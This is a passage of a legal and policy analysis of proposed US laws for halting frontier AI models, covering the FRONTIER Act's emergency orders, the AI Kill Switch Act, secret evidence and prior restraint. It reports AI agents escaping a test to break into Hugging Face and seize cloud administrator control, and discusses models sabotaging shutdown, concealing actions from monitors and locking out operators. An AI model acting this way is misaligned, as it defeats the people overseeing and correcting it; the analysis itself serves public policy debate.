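Before issuing the order, the secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and respond. The secretary may skip these steps if the risk is too imminent to leave time for them, but must then explain why in writing when delivering the order and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem afterwards. The bill sets no minimum length for the notice, so the 90 minutes that Anthropic reportedly had to take Fable down might have been enough if officials had also listened to the company's answer.

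Even a provisional order must contain a good deal more than the Commerce Department's letter about Fable. It has to:

- name the developer and the models;
- describe "with reasonable particularity" what creates the risk;
- state the preliminary basis for the order;
- set out the restrictions and a timetable for obeying them;
- give the criteria for lifting the order;
- describe any corrective action that would remove the danger.

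The last two items would force officials to agree on what they want. In June, David Sacks and an administration official gave conflicting conditions for Fable's return. The secretary can still issue an order if nobody knows of a corrective action, which makes sense because a danger nobody can fix may be the most serious.

An order can be limited to certain users, uses or means of access, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. The bill does not require the secretary to choose the mildest measure that would work, but the secretary must lift any part of an order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, which has a similar effect. So if the danger comes from one tool, the developer can ask the secretary to lift the order for the rest of the model, and the secretary must answer within 14 days.

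Under the bill, a catastrophic risk can arise from how a developer stores a model, but an order can suspend only development, deployment and internal use. A developer could stop all three and still leave a checkpoint on a badly protected server, where it could be stolen.

### Repaired models and successors

Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers any version of the model made by altering its weights, such as by training it further, compressing it or merging it with another model. It also covers later models if their training relies in substantial part on the halted model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Without this rule, a developer could distil the halted model into a new one and release that instead.

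The rule could also hinder repairs. If the developer retrains a halted model to remove the danger, the result is still a modified version, so the order still applies to it. If the order suspends all development, even the retraining would be illegal. The secretary can avoid this by permitting repair work in the order, but the bill does not require the secretary to do so.

Developers often use an existing model to produce training material for the next one, and the bill does not define "in substantial part". An order against one model might therefore also stop its successor, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the successor.

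A company that disobeys an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Disobeying for a hundred days would cost up to $1 billion per violation, which a company worth $900 billion could afford. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks an order or directs somebody else to break it.

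### A clock that can run for 135 days

The bill gives each step a deadline. If everyone takes as long as the bill allows, the timetable is as follows:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves the provisional order, and it takes effect |
| 3 | Congress has received a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide after the hearing |
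| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order lapses, unless the secretary has renewed it |
| 225 | The first renewal lapses, unless the secretary has renewed the order again |

The decision after the hearing is due within 30 days of the application, so applying earlier brings the deadline forward. The provisional order also lapses seven days after that decision if those seven days end before day 45. If the developer applies on day 1 and the secretary decides on day 15, the provisional order ends on day 22 unless the secretary has issued a final order.

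If the developer applies, the secretary cannot issue a final order before deciding the application. The existing order therefore lapses on day 45 if the secretary misses the deadline. If the developer doesn't apply, the secretary can issue a final order as soon as the ten days are over.

A final order requires a full written finding that states the facts and the main reasons. If the secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, officials must apply them and attach the results. This gives the secretary a reason not to publish methods, because without them officials have no duty to do an assessment.

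Each final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it any number of times. Three renewals would bring the halt to 405 days. But every renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, so this automatic expiry is much stronger than the one in pesticide law, where EPA only has to announce that it intends to cancel the registration.

The secretary also cannot restart the clock by issuing a second provisional order for the same activity, unless the facts are materially different.

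### The hearing and "adequate evidence"

The secretary can choose a hearing officer to run the hearing. The developer must receive all the information the secretary relied on, and the bill makes no exception for classified material. The secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

The bill does not define that phrase, and courts do not commonly use it as a standard. Federal purchasing rules use it for the immediate suspension of a government contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief that the contractor committed a particular act. That is close to probable cause. If judges borrowed this meaning, a developer could lose the hearing even if its model was more likely safe than dangerous. A developer would argue that the phrase must require stronger evidence after a month's halt than on the first day.

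The wording also fits contractors better than AI models. Adequate evidence can show a past act, such as a contractor paying a bribe, but the secretary has to prove a risk, and the bill doesn't specify how large that risk must be.

Some of the evidence might come from the private verifiers, which could serve a role like the grand jury's in Mallen's case. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The secretary can also ignore a referral.

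Verifiers would have mixed incentives. If a verifier misses a danger and people die, their families can sue it only for wilful misconduct. This immunity does not cover a developer's losses from a false alarm, so a verifier might hesitate to raise one. But a verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unsafe and it had not reported the problem.

### Why a court may never see the first order

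A developer ordinarily cannot challenge a provisional order in court. It can sue only after the secretary issues a final order, and only in the federal district court in Washington. The judge must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for a ruling. If the secretary issued the final order on day 45, the developer sued at once, and the judge ruled as quickly as Harvey did in *Dow v. Blum*, the ruling would come on about day 82.

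The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the judge suspends it. Judges can usually suspend an official decision if the challenger is likely to win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. The bill appears to require more, because the judge must first determine that the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

The secretary could avoid this review by halting a model for up to 45 days and letting the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. The secretary would then never have to show a judge that the facts justified the halt. The Fable controls lasted only 18 days, so a similar order under this bill could have begun and ended without ordinary court review. The public might not see the reasons either, because the secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones.

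The bill makes one exception, for claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the act, violates the Constitution. A developer could go to court on day 0 and argue that a 45-day halt without review by a judge denies it due process. It could cite *Barry v. Barchi*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court found a 15-day suspension unconstitutional when the state had set no date for a prompt hearing. The government would answer that this bill sets dates, and that the Court allowed up to 90 days in *Mallen*. The developer could reply that an independent grand jury had already found probable cause against Mallen.

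It is less clear whether the exception covers a claim that officials halted a particular model to punish its developer, because that claim would challenge the order rather than section 8. A court might still hear it, since judges want very clear wording before concluding that Congress has barred a constitutional claim.

The developer's quickest remedy is therefore to apply to have the order lifted, although the secretary who issued the order also answers the application. The secretary must answer in writing within 14 days. In *Hodel*, officials had five days to answer a mine operator's request for temporary relief.

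### The only permitted route

Section 8 would also reduce the government's power, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law could authorise such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned section 8, and a developer could sue immediately over a restriction that broke this rule. Officials could no longer rely on broad readings of the Defense Production Act or the Communications Act to impose one.

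Whether the ban applies depends on the government's reason for acting, so it might not prevent another Fable order. Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence services. If officials gave only that reason, they could argue that export law still applied. The developer would point out that the clause also covers actions that rest "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk. A statement like Sacks's, that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, would support that argument.

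Informal pressure would be harder to stop. The bill makes an unauthorised restriction unenforceable, but a phone call asking a company to delay a release was never enforceable. A company that complies because it depends on government contracts may not want to sue.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) approaches the problem from the engineering side. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have 90 days to write rules requiring developers to be able to:

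- stop a system from running;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use;
- shut the system down completely.

The FRONTIER Act has no express version of this requirement. In writing the rules, the department must consider milder measures, such as slowing a system, switching off one of its abilities, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The department's voluntary shutdown standards would be due after 180 days, three months later than the mandatory rules.

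The bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices, a threshold close to the FRONTIER Act's. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous year and offer it to others, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would be exempt even if its models were dangerous.

The department can issue an order only after it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

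- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

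Only one of these requires any harm. Read literally, the last would include an office assistant that misunderstands its task and books the wrong sort of meeting. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. The order must also be proportionate to the incident, so the assistant's mistake would not justify a shutdown. Still, the department would have wide discretion over which incidents to act on.

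The bill gives no express power to stop training. An order to stop a system from running might interrupt reinforcement learning, but pretraining could continue.

Under the Kill Switch Act, a developer that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has obeyed. The department must then check, by audit or inspection if necessary. These checks would help with internal use, which customers cannot observe. The FRONTIER Act penalizes disobedience but has no similar duty to verify. The department can impose the Kill Switch Act's penalty of up to $20 million a day only after a hearing.

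The developer has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The department has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. A missed deadline therefore favours the government, whereas under the FRONTIER Act it eventually frees the developer.

The developer can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. It doesn't have to wait for the department's answer, so judges could be involved on the first day. But the bill doesn't entitle the developer to see the evidence. An order also has no expiry date, and the department doesn't have to state what would end it. If the court upheld the order, the developer might have no way to force a new decision a year later, even if it had fixed the problem.

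### Why the Hugging Face breach may not qualify

According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, Lieu and Moran cited the breach at Hugging Face when they introduced the bill. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, but the bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

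Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the main model in the breach was unreleased. This second obstacle looks smaller, because the bill defines a covered system by its training cost alone. The requirement to offer the technology to others applies to the company, and OpenAI meets it with other models.

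The department could also try to get around the testing exclusion by arguing that the test took place on OpenAI's servers, while the break-in happened outside the test, on the servers of a company that had not agreed to take part. The bill also defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI had lost control of the environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" this way, and OpenAI was running a structured test. A judge could reasonably decide either way, and that uncertainty is a problem for officials who need to act within hours.

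The dates help explain the mismatch. The draft is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its involvement. The sponsors evidently had a text before the public knew about the breach, though the breach may have given them a reason to introduce the bill when they did.

An exclusion for testing is sensible because testers try to make a model misbehave so that they can correct it, and they would do less of this if every success could lead to a shutdown. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the breach by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

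### Four situations under the two bills

The two triggers would catch different problems:

| Situation | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak lets users get help with a cyber weapon, but nobody has used it | Yes, if the likely damage is large enough | Probably not, since the model is doing what its user wants |
| A research model escapes a training environment and harms nobody | Only if officials can foresee a catastrophe | Probably, as a loss of control |
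| Researchers forecast that a model in training will be able to attack hospitals | Possibly, as an impending risk | No |
| A coding agent hides from monitoring software that it has deleted files | Not without a path to a catastrophe | Yes, as concealment |

The AI Kill Switch Act mainly addresses systems that disobey. It is poorly suited to criminal misuse, because a model that helps a criminal has not escaped control in the usual sense. Officials could argue that the developer never intended the criminal's goal. Without that argument, they would have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Fable dispute concerned such misuse, so the bill would probably not have applied to it.

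The evidence is easier to judge under the AI Kill Switch Act, because an incident leaves records and officials do not have to predict what will happen next. A small incident can also be a useful warning, as the one with OpenAI's message boards was. But the government cannot act under the bill until an incident has happened, and the first attack by a very capable model might do serious harm.

If Congress passed both bills as they stand, they would also conflict. The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention section 8, so the FRONTIER Act would forbid Homeland Security from using its power because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The department could act against a model that had concealed a minor error, but might have to leave the most dangerous models to the Secretary of Commerce. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to either bill.

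### Critics and supporters

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier object that it is still unclear who should be able to trigger an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The FRONTIER Act answers the first two questions fairly well, since it names one official and lets that official specify which activities must stop. The third objection is strong against both bills, because "present or impending" sets no limit on how distant a disaster may be, and an unintended goal can be trivial.

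CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* objects to the Act on security grounds. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. The next year, researchers found a flaw that let other people exploit that access. The article argues that a mandatory kill switch would likewise build a deliberate weakness into systems that banks, power grids and water suppliers increasingly depend on. It also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI agents that developers can turn off remotely.

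The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than it sounds. The article acknowledges that the chip endangered secrecy, whereas a kill switch endangers availability. The AI Kill Switch Act also leaves the developer in control of the switch and does not give the government a key. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and so could an intruder with enough access to those servers.

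A fast central switch is an attractive target because anyone who got control of a cut-off system like OpenAI's could cause a sudden outage. That risk is a good reason to require several people to approve a shutdown and to keep backups ready, but it doesn't show that developers would be safer without a reliable way to stop their models.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the bill as policy inspired by science fiction, and describes a rogue AI that changes its servers' passwords to lock out the people trying to stop it. That scenario is more plausible than the article suggests. In July OpenAI's agents gained administrator control over part of the company's cloud infrastructure, although they are not known to have locked anyone out. A legal order is useless if the developer cannot stop the system, which is the best argument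 for requiring developers to have a way to stop their systems before an order is issued.

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act include the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, another group that campaigns on AI risk. An article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents both bills as a federal counterpart to the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promises that the FRONTIER Act will give developers "clear rules of the road", and his Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin calls its approach targeted.

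### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill appears to have had a committee vote. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee to amend and vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. Because of the Hugging Face breach, he wanted to add rules on containing models. Such rules could do more than section 8 to prevent a similar escape, because they would apply before anyone knew an emergency was coming.

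The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. He has called the bill "a common sense idea" and wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

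The FRONTIER Act's prospects may depend less on section 8 than on its effect on state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reports. On 19 November Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic co-sponsor, published an outline of an alternative in which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from going further than federal law, so Trahan's version would remove one of his objections. But it would give developers less of the national uniformity that Obernolte's bill offers them in return for accepting the halt power. Trahan had not published bill text by the end of November.

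## Orders that rest on secret evidence

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer under a halt order see the secretary's evidence, even if it is classified. A secretary whose best evidence came from a spy might have to choose between exposing the spy and dropping the evidence. The Constitution guarantees developers less access than the bill would. Judges have worked out what it requires mainly in cases about foreign investors and suspected terrorist groups.

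### What Ralls was entitled to see

In March 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four small firms that planned to build wind farms in Oregon. The sites were in and around restricted airspace that the Navy used for training. That summer the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal departments that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, told Ralls to stop building. In September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the firms within 90 days, under a part of the Defense Production Act that lets the president block or undo such purchases.

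In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the government had violated due process by not telling Ralls what the evidence was, even though Ralls had answered the committee's questions. The government had to tell Ralls what it intended to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but could withhold the classified evidence. A company that has to guess what worries the government may attend many meetings without ever addressing the government's mistake.

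The government also argued that Ralls had given up its rights by completing the purchase before asking for clearance. The court disagreed, since asking first was voluntary. A developer that released a model without showing it to the government could make the same argument, because giving the government early access is also voluntary.

The D.C. Circuit applied the rule again in August 2026. The Defense Department had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on a public list of "Chinese military companies" without first showing it any evidence. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote that national security alone does not justify postponing disclosure, and that officials need a specific reason why warning the particular company would do harm. Officials had argued that companies might hide their ties to the Chinese state,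 but they could not explain why Hesai, already on the list, would wait for a new warning before doing so. Officials halting a model would have a better reason if, for example, they had evidence that the developer was about to copy the weights to a hidden server.

Winning such a case may not lift the order. The court told the department to give Hesai a proper chance to respond but did not cancel the listing, and Obama's order also stayed in force after Ralls won its case. A developer could therefore prove that officials had wrongly withheld evidence and still have to keep its system offline.

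These rulings also leave open whether the government can justify an order with classified evidence alone. In a 2010 case about an Iranian opposition group on the State Department's terrorism list, the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that it had never decided this. The unclassified evidence had been enough in each earlier case.

### The evidence the TikTok judges set aside

Judges avoided the same question in the TikTok litigation. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) describes the 2024 law that effectively required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the video app to keep it operating in the United States. When TikTok sued, the Justice Department filed some of its evidence in classified form, so the company and its lawyers could not read it. TikTok asked the D.C. Circuit to disregard that evidence or appoint a special master, an outsider who would examine it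 for the court.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the law in December 2024 without relying on the classified filings. The Supreme Court did the same in January 2025 in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, and stated in a footnote that its analysis rested on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion and warned that secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns".

The judges could rule without the secret evidence because the public evidence was strong. TikTok collected data on about 170 million Americans, and Chinese law can require companies to give data to the government. But members of Congress had received classified briefings before they voted, so secret evidence probably still influenced the law.

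A judge reviewing an emergency halt might not have this option. Congress had worried about TikTok for years and gave it about nine months to comply, but officials who halt a model within hours may have one intelligence report and little else. The judge would then have to either ignore the report and rule against the government, or rule against the developer based on evidence it has never seen.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

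The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk as a result of the contract dispute in which Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

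According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic publicly rejected Hegseth's ultimatum on 26 February 2026. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

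The legal paperwork came afterwards and cited two laws. A 2010 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an "adversary" might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives agencies a similar power. It normally entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond, but officials can postpone both for urgent national security reasons.

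Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. The exclusion took effect immediately, and the company had 30 days to appeal to the department. It learned the reasons only after it sued. The reasons were in a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and by 24 March Michael had stopped claiming that it could. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, found that Anthropic could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding if officials had told it about their concern beforehand.

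Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March because they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 27 August she ruled that they were retaliation and that the government had denied the company due process. She found no urgency that could excuse the lack of a prior hearing. The Pentagon had planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Secrecy was unnecessary too, since the government later filed its whole record publicly.

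That record also helped prove the retaliation. In his memorandum, Michael complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and he wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. If the Pentagon had classified the memorandum, Anthropic might never have learned what it said or when he wrote it.

The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the 2018 law, refused in April to suspend the designation during the lawsuit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's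 conclusion that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk.

Katsas had given part of his reasoning at the May hearing, where he said it made no difference whether the danger lay in the current Claude or in the version the military would need three months later, because the later version would be totally different (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

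Katsas's worry is reasonable, because a supplier could hide a harmful behaviour in a new model and the customer's tests might miss it. But the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. Only the government's distrust of Anthropic set the company apart. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends that distrust on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin's ruling allows, but it does not explain why officials could not give the company a hearing first.

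Other critics focus on how the D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now know less about what might count as a risk.

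On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. One of its arguments is that Hegseth did not give the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled on the request. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October.

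The designation never took Claude offline for the public, so neither ruling decides how much evidence the government must show a developer it orders to halt. A developer would cite Lin's ruling that the government must first tell an American company its concerns unless the matter is urgent, while the government would cite the D.C. Circuit's deference.

### Four ways to test secret evidence

Sometimes part of the evidence really does have to stay secret. Courts can still test it, and they can combine the following methods.

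Officials can give the company an unclassified summary of the evidence. In American criminal trials, a judge may accept a summary in place of classified evidence only if it leaves the defendant substantially as able to mount a defence as the evidence itself would. Summaries work well for evidence of dangerous capabilities, because officials can describe what a model did without revealing how to build a weapon. But the government writes the summary, and the company cannot rebut a vague one. When officials cited a "national security threat" over Fable, Anthropic's engineers had nothing to check.

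A judge can also inspect the evidence in private. This protects a source well, and the judge may notice that a document does not support what officials claim about it. But it is a poor way to find technical mistakes. Michael's memorandum would have seemed plausible to anybody who did not know how the military installs Claude, and a judge reading it alone would have had nobody to explain the error. Private inspection works better when the dispute is about an informant's reliability, since the developer would probably have little to say about that.

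Lawyers with security clearances can see the evidence and challenge it for the company. In 2012 a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that the Treasury should, where feasible, have offered an Islamic charity in Oregon either access for such a lawyer or a summary of the evidence before relying on classified material against it. The court still upheld the charity's designation because the evidence was strong enough. British courts use a similar system of "special advocates", who generally cannot discuss the case with their client once they have seen the secret material.

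Under that rule, a lawyer might have to find a flaw in a hacking test without asking the engineers who built the model. A court could also let a few cleared engineers see the evidence. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance from the Pentagon after 18 months of vetting, so a large developer may already have suitable staff. A start-up probably would not, and could not get its engineers cleared during an emergency. If the secret belongs to a rival, the developer's engineers should not see it. Courts in commercial cases often restrict such material to outside lawyers and experts.

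The fourth method is an independent technical panel, which could test the government's claim. If officials say that a secret prompt makes a model write working attack code, the panel could try the prompt on that model and on competing models, then tell the judge whether it worked and whether it gave attackers anything new. This would have settled much of the argument over Fable without publishing the jailbreak.

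Such a panel would have to exist before the emergency, because few people understand frontier models well and have no ties to a developer or the government. It could not verify an informant's report. It could also repeat Michael's mistake if its members understood the model but not how the company runs it, so it would need to be able to question the developer's staff.

### What a developer needs to know to fix a model

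A developer can rarely fix a fault that nobody has described to it. It could add filters against every misuse it can think of, but these would also block honest users, and the developer would not know whether the filters had fixed the fault. Anthropic could train its new filter for Fable because it knew what Amazon's jailbreak was.

The government could offer a blind test instead. The developer would submit a repaired model, and officials would say only whether it passed. This keeps the attack method secret, but each attempt might take days while the model stays offline, and a model could pass by resisting one form of the attack while remaining vulnerable to others. A blind test makes most sense when telling the developer the method would be dangerous, for example because officials suspect one of its employees.

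Officials usually have much less reason to hide a dangerous capability from the developer than from the public, because the developer already has the model and can investigate the capability. Classified weapons knowledge is an exception. If a model designs a nuclear weapon, an official who confirms that the design would work reveals a secret. But the official could still tell the developer which subject to block.

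The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar problem in a 2009 case about terrorism suspects whom Britain had detained. It held that they had to know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates useful instructions. General assertions were not enough if the decisive evidence was secret. A company losing the use of a model has a weaker claim than a person in prison, but it needs specific information for the same reason. For AI, the minimum might look like this:

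| The secret | What officials could withhold | What the developer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence source | Who supplied the information and how | The model involved, what happened to it and roughly when |
| A dangerous capability | Which of the model's answers are correct | The subject, how users got the answers and what a repair must achieve |
| A rival's trade secret | The rival's code, data and methods | What the halted model did and under what conditions |

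Even a date can endanger a source. If only three people knew that thieves had copied a model's weights on 14 September, disclosing the exact day might identify the source. Officials could instead say that the theft happened in September. The developer would then have to search 30 days of logs rather than one, but it could still look for signs of the theft and show the judge what it found.

During an attack, officials could issue the order first and provide this information within a day or two. It would usually fit on a page, and the people who asked for the halt should already know most of it. If they can't describe the problem in even this much detail, they will also struggle to tell whether the developer has fixed it.

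## The hydrogen bomb article of 1979 and the free speech objection

Officials can often keep their own evidence secret, but American law makes it much harder for them to stop others from publishing. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press, and judges are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a government act that stops expression in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. If a halted model counts as speech, the government may have to meet a far stricter test than it did for poultry or pesticides.

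### The article and the injunction

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin. "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" explained how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked it to check the facts. The department replied that much of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

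Judge Robert Warren heard both sides the next day and issued a temporary restraining order. The magazine argued that anyone diligent could find the same information in public sources. The government accepted that some of it was public, but said scattered facts can become dangerous once someone selects and connects the right ones. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the article's main design ideas did not appear in the public literature.

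In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the hydrogen bomb sooner, at a time when only five countries had one. He did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, though, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear secrecy.

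Warren's decision rested on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe a cherished right, but the error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war. The trouble with this reasoning is that almost any risk of annihilation, however small, would outweigh a magazine article, and Warren never estimated how likely the article was to lead to nuclear war. He also rejected a proposal to appoint a panel of experts, because he thought it would only add more opinions.

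Anthropic made an argument much like the magazine's when it said that other public models could write the same exploit as Fable. Warren's answer would be weaker against Anthropic's argument, because Morland had done the difficult work of putting the pieces together, while an attacker could get the whole exploit from a rival model.

The injunction covered only the technical passages. According to one affidavit, which the magazine printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic secret was in eleven lines of the manuscript. But the order also made the case hard to debate in public. In a June 1979 recording from Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, complained that he could not discuss what the article said or confirm whether other published material matched it.

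In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter describing much the same design, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The injunction had delayed the article for about six months but had not kept the design secret. Because the case ended there, no higher court decided whether Warren was right.

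### Why judges presume that prior restraints are invalid

A writer who faces punishment after publication has at least published, and a jury may acquit. A prior restraint depends on a prediction of harm, which the public cannot judge because it never sees what the government stopped. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, since people will blame them for a disaster but rarely notice a missing article.

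The U.S. Supreme Court established the presumption against blocking publication in advance in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law allowed judges to shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and Minnesota had used it against a Minneapolis paper that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Court struck the law down, but said the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

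In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers. Justice Potter Stewart, one of the six, wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met that test and was comparable to the troop ship example in *Near*. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they concerned past events, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had covered them. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed injunctions against revealing weapons data. A dedicated law on AI halts would give the government a similar advantage, though a statute cannot override the First Amendment.

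In both cases, the government had to persuade a judge before it could stop publication. The Supreme Court ruled in the Pentagon Papers case only 15 days after the first restraining order.

### The safeguards of *Freedman v. Maryland*

Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the censors would have approved it, but convicted him anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965).

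Maryland's censors had no deadline, and a cinema owner whose film they rejected had to sue to get it shown. In the one reported case that gave the timing, the first court ruling came after four months and the final one after six. Justice William Brennan warned that a censor may care less than a judge about free expression, because "the censor's business is to censor". Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case.

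Brennan did not forbid states to require films in advance, but he set three conditions:

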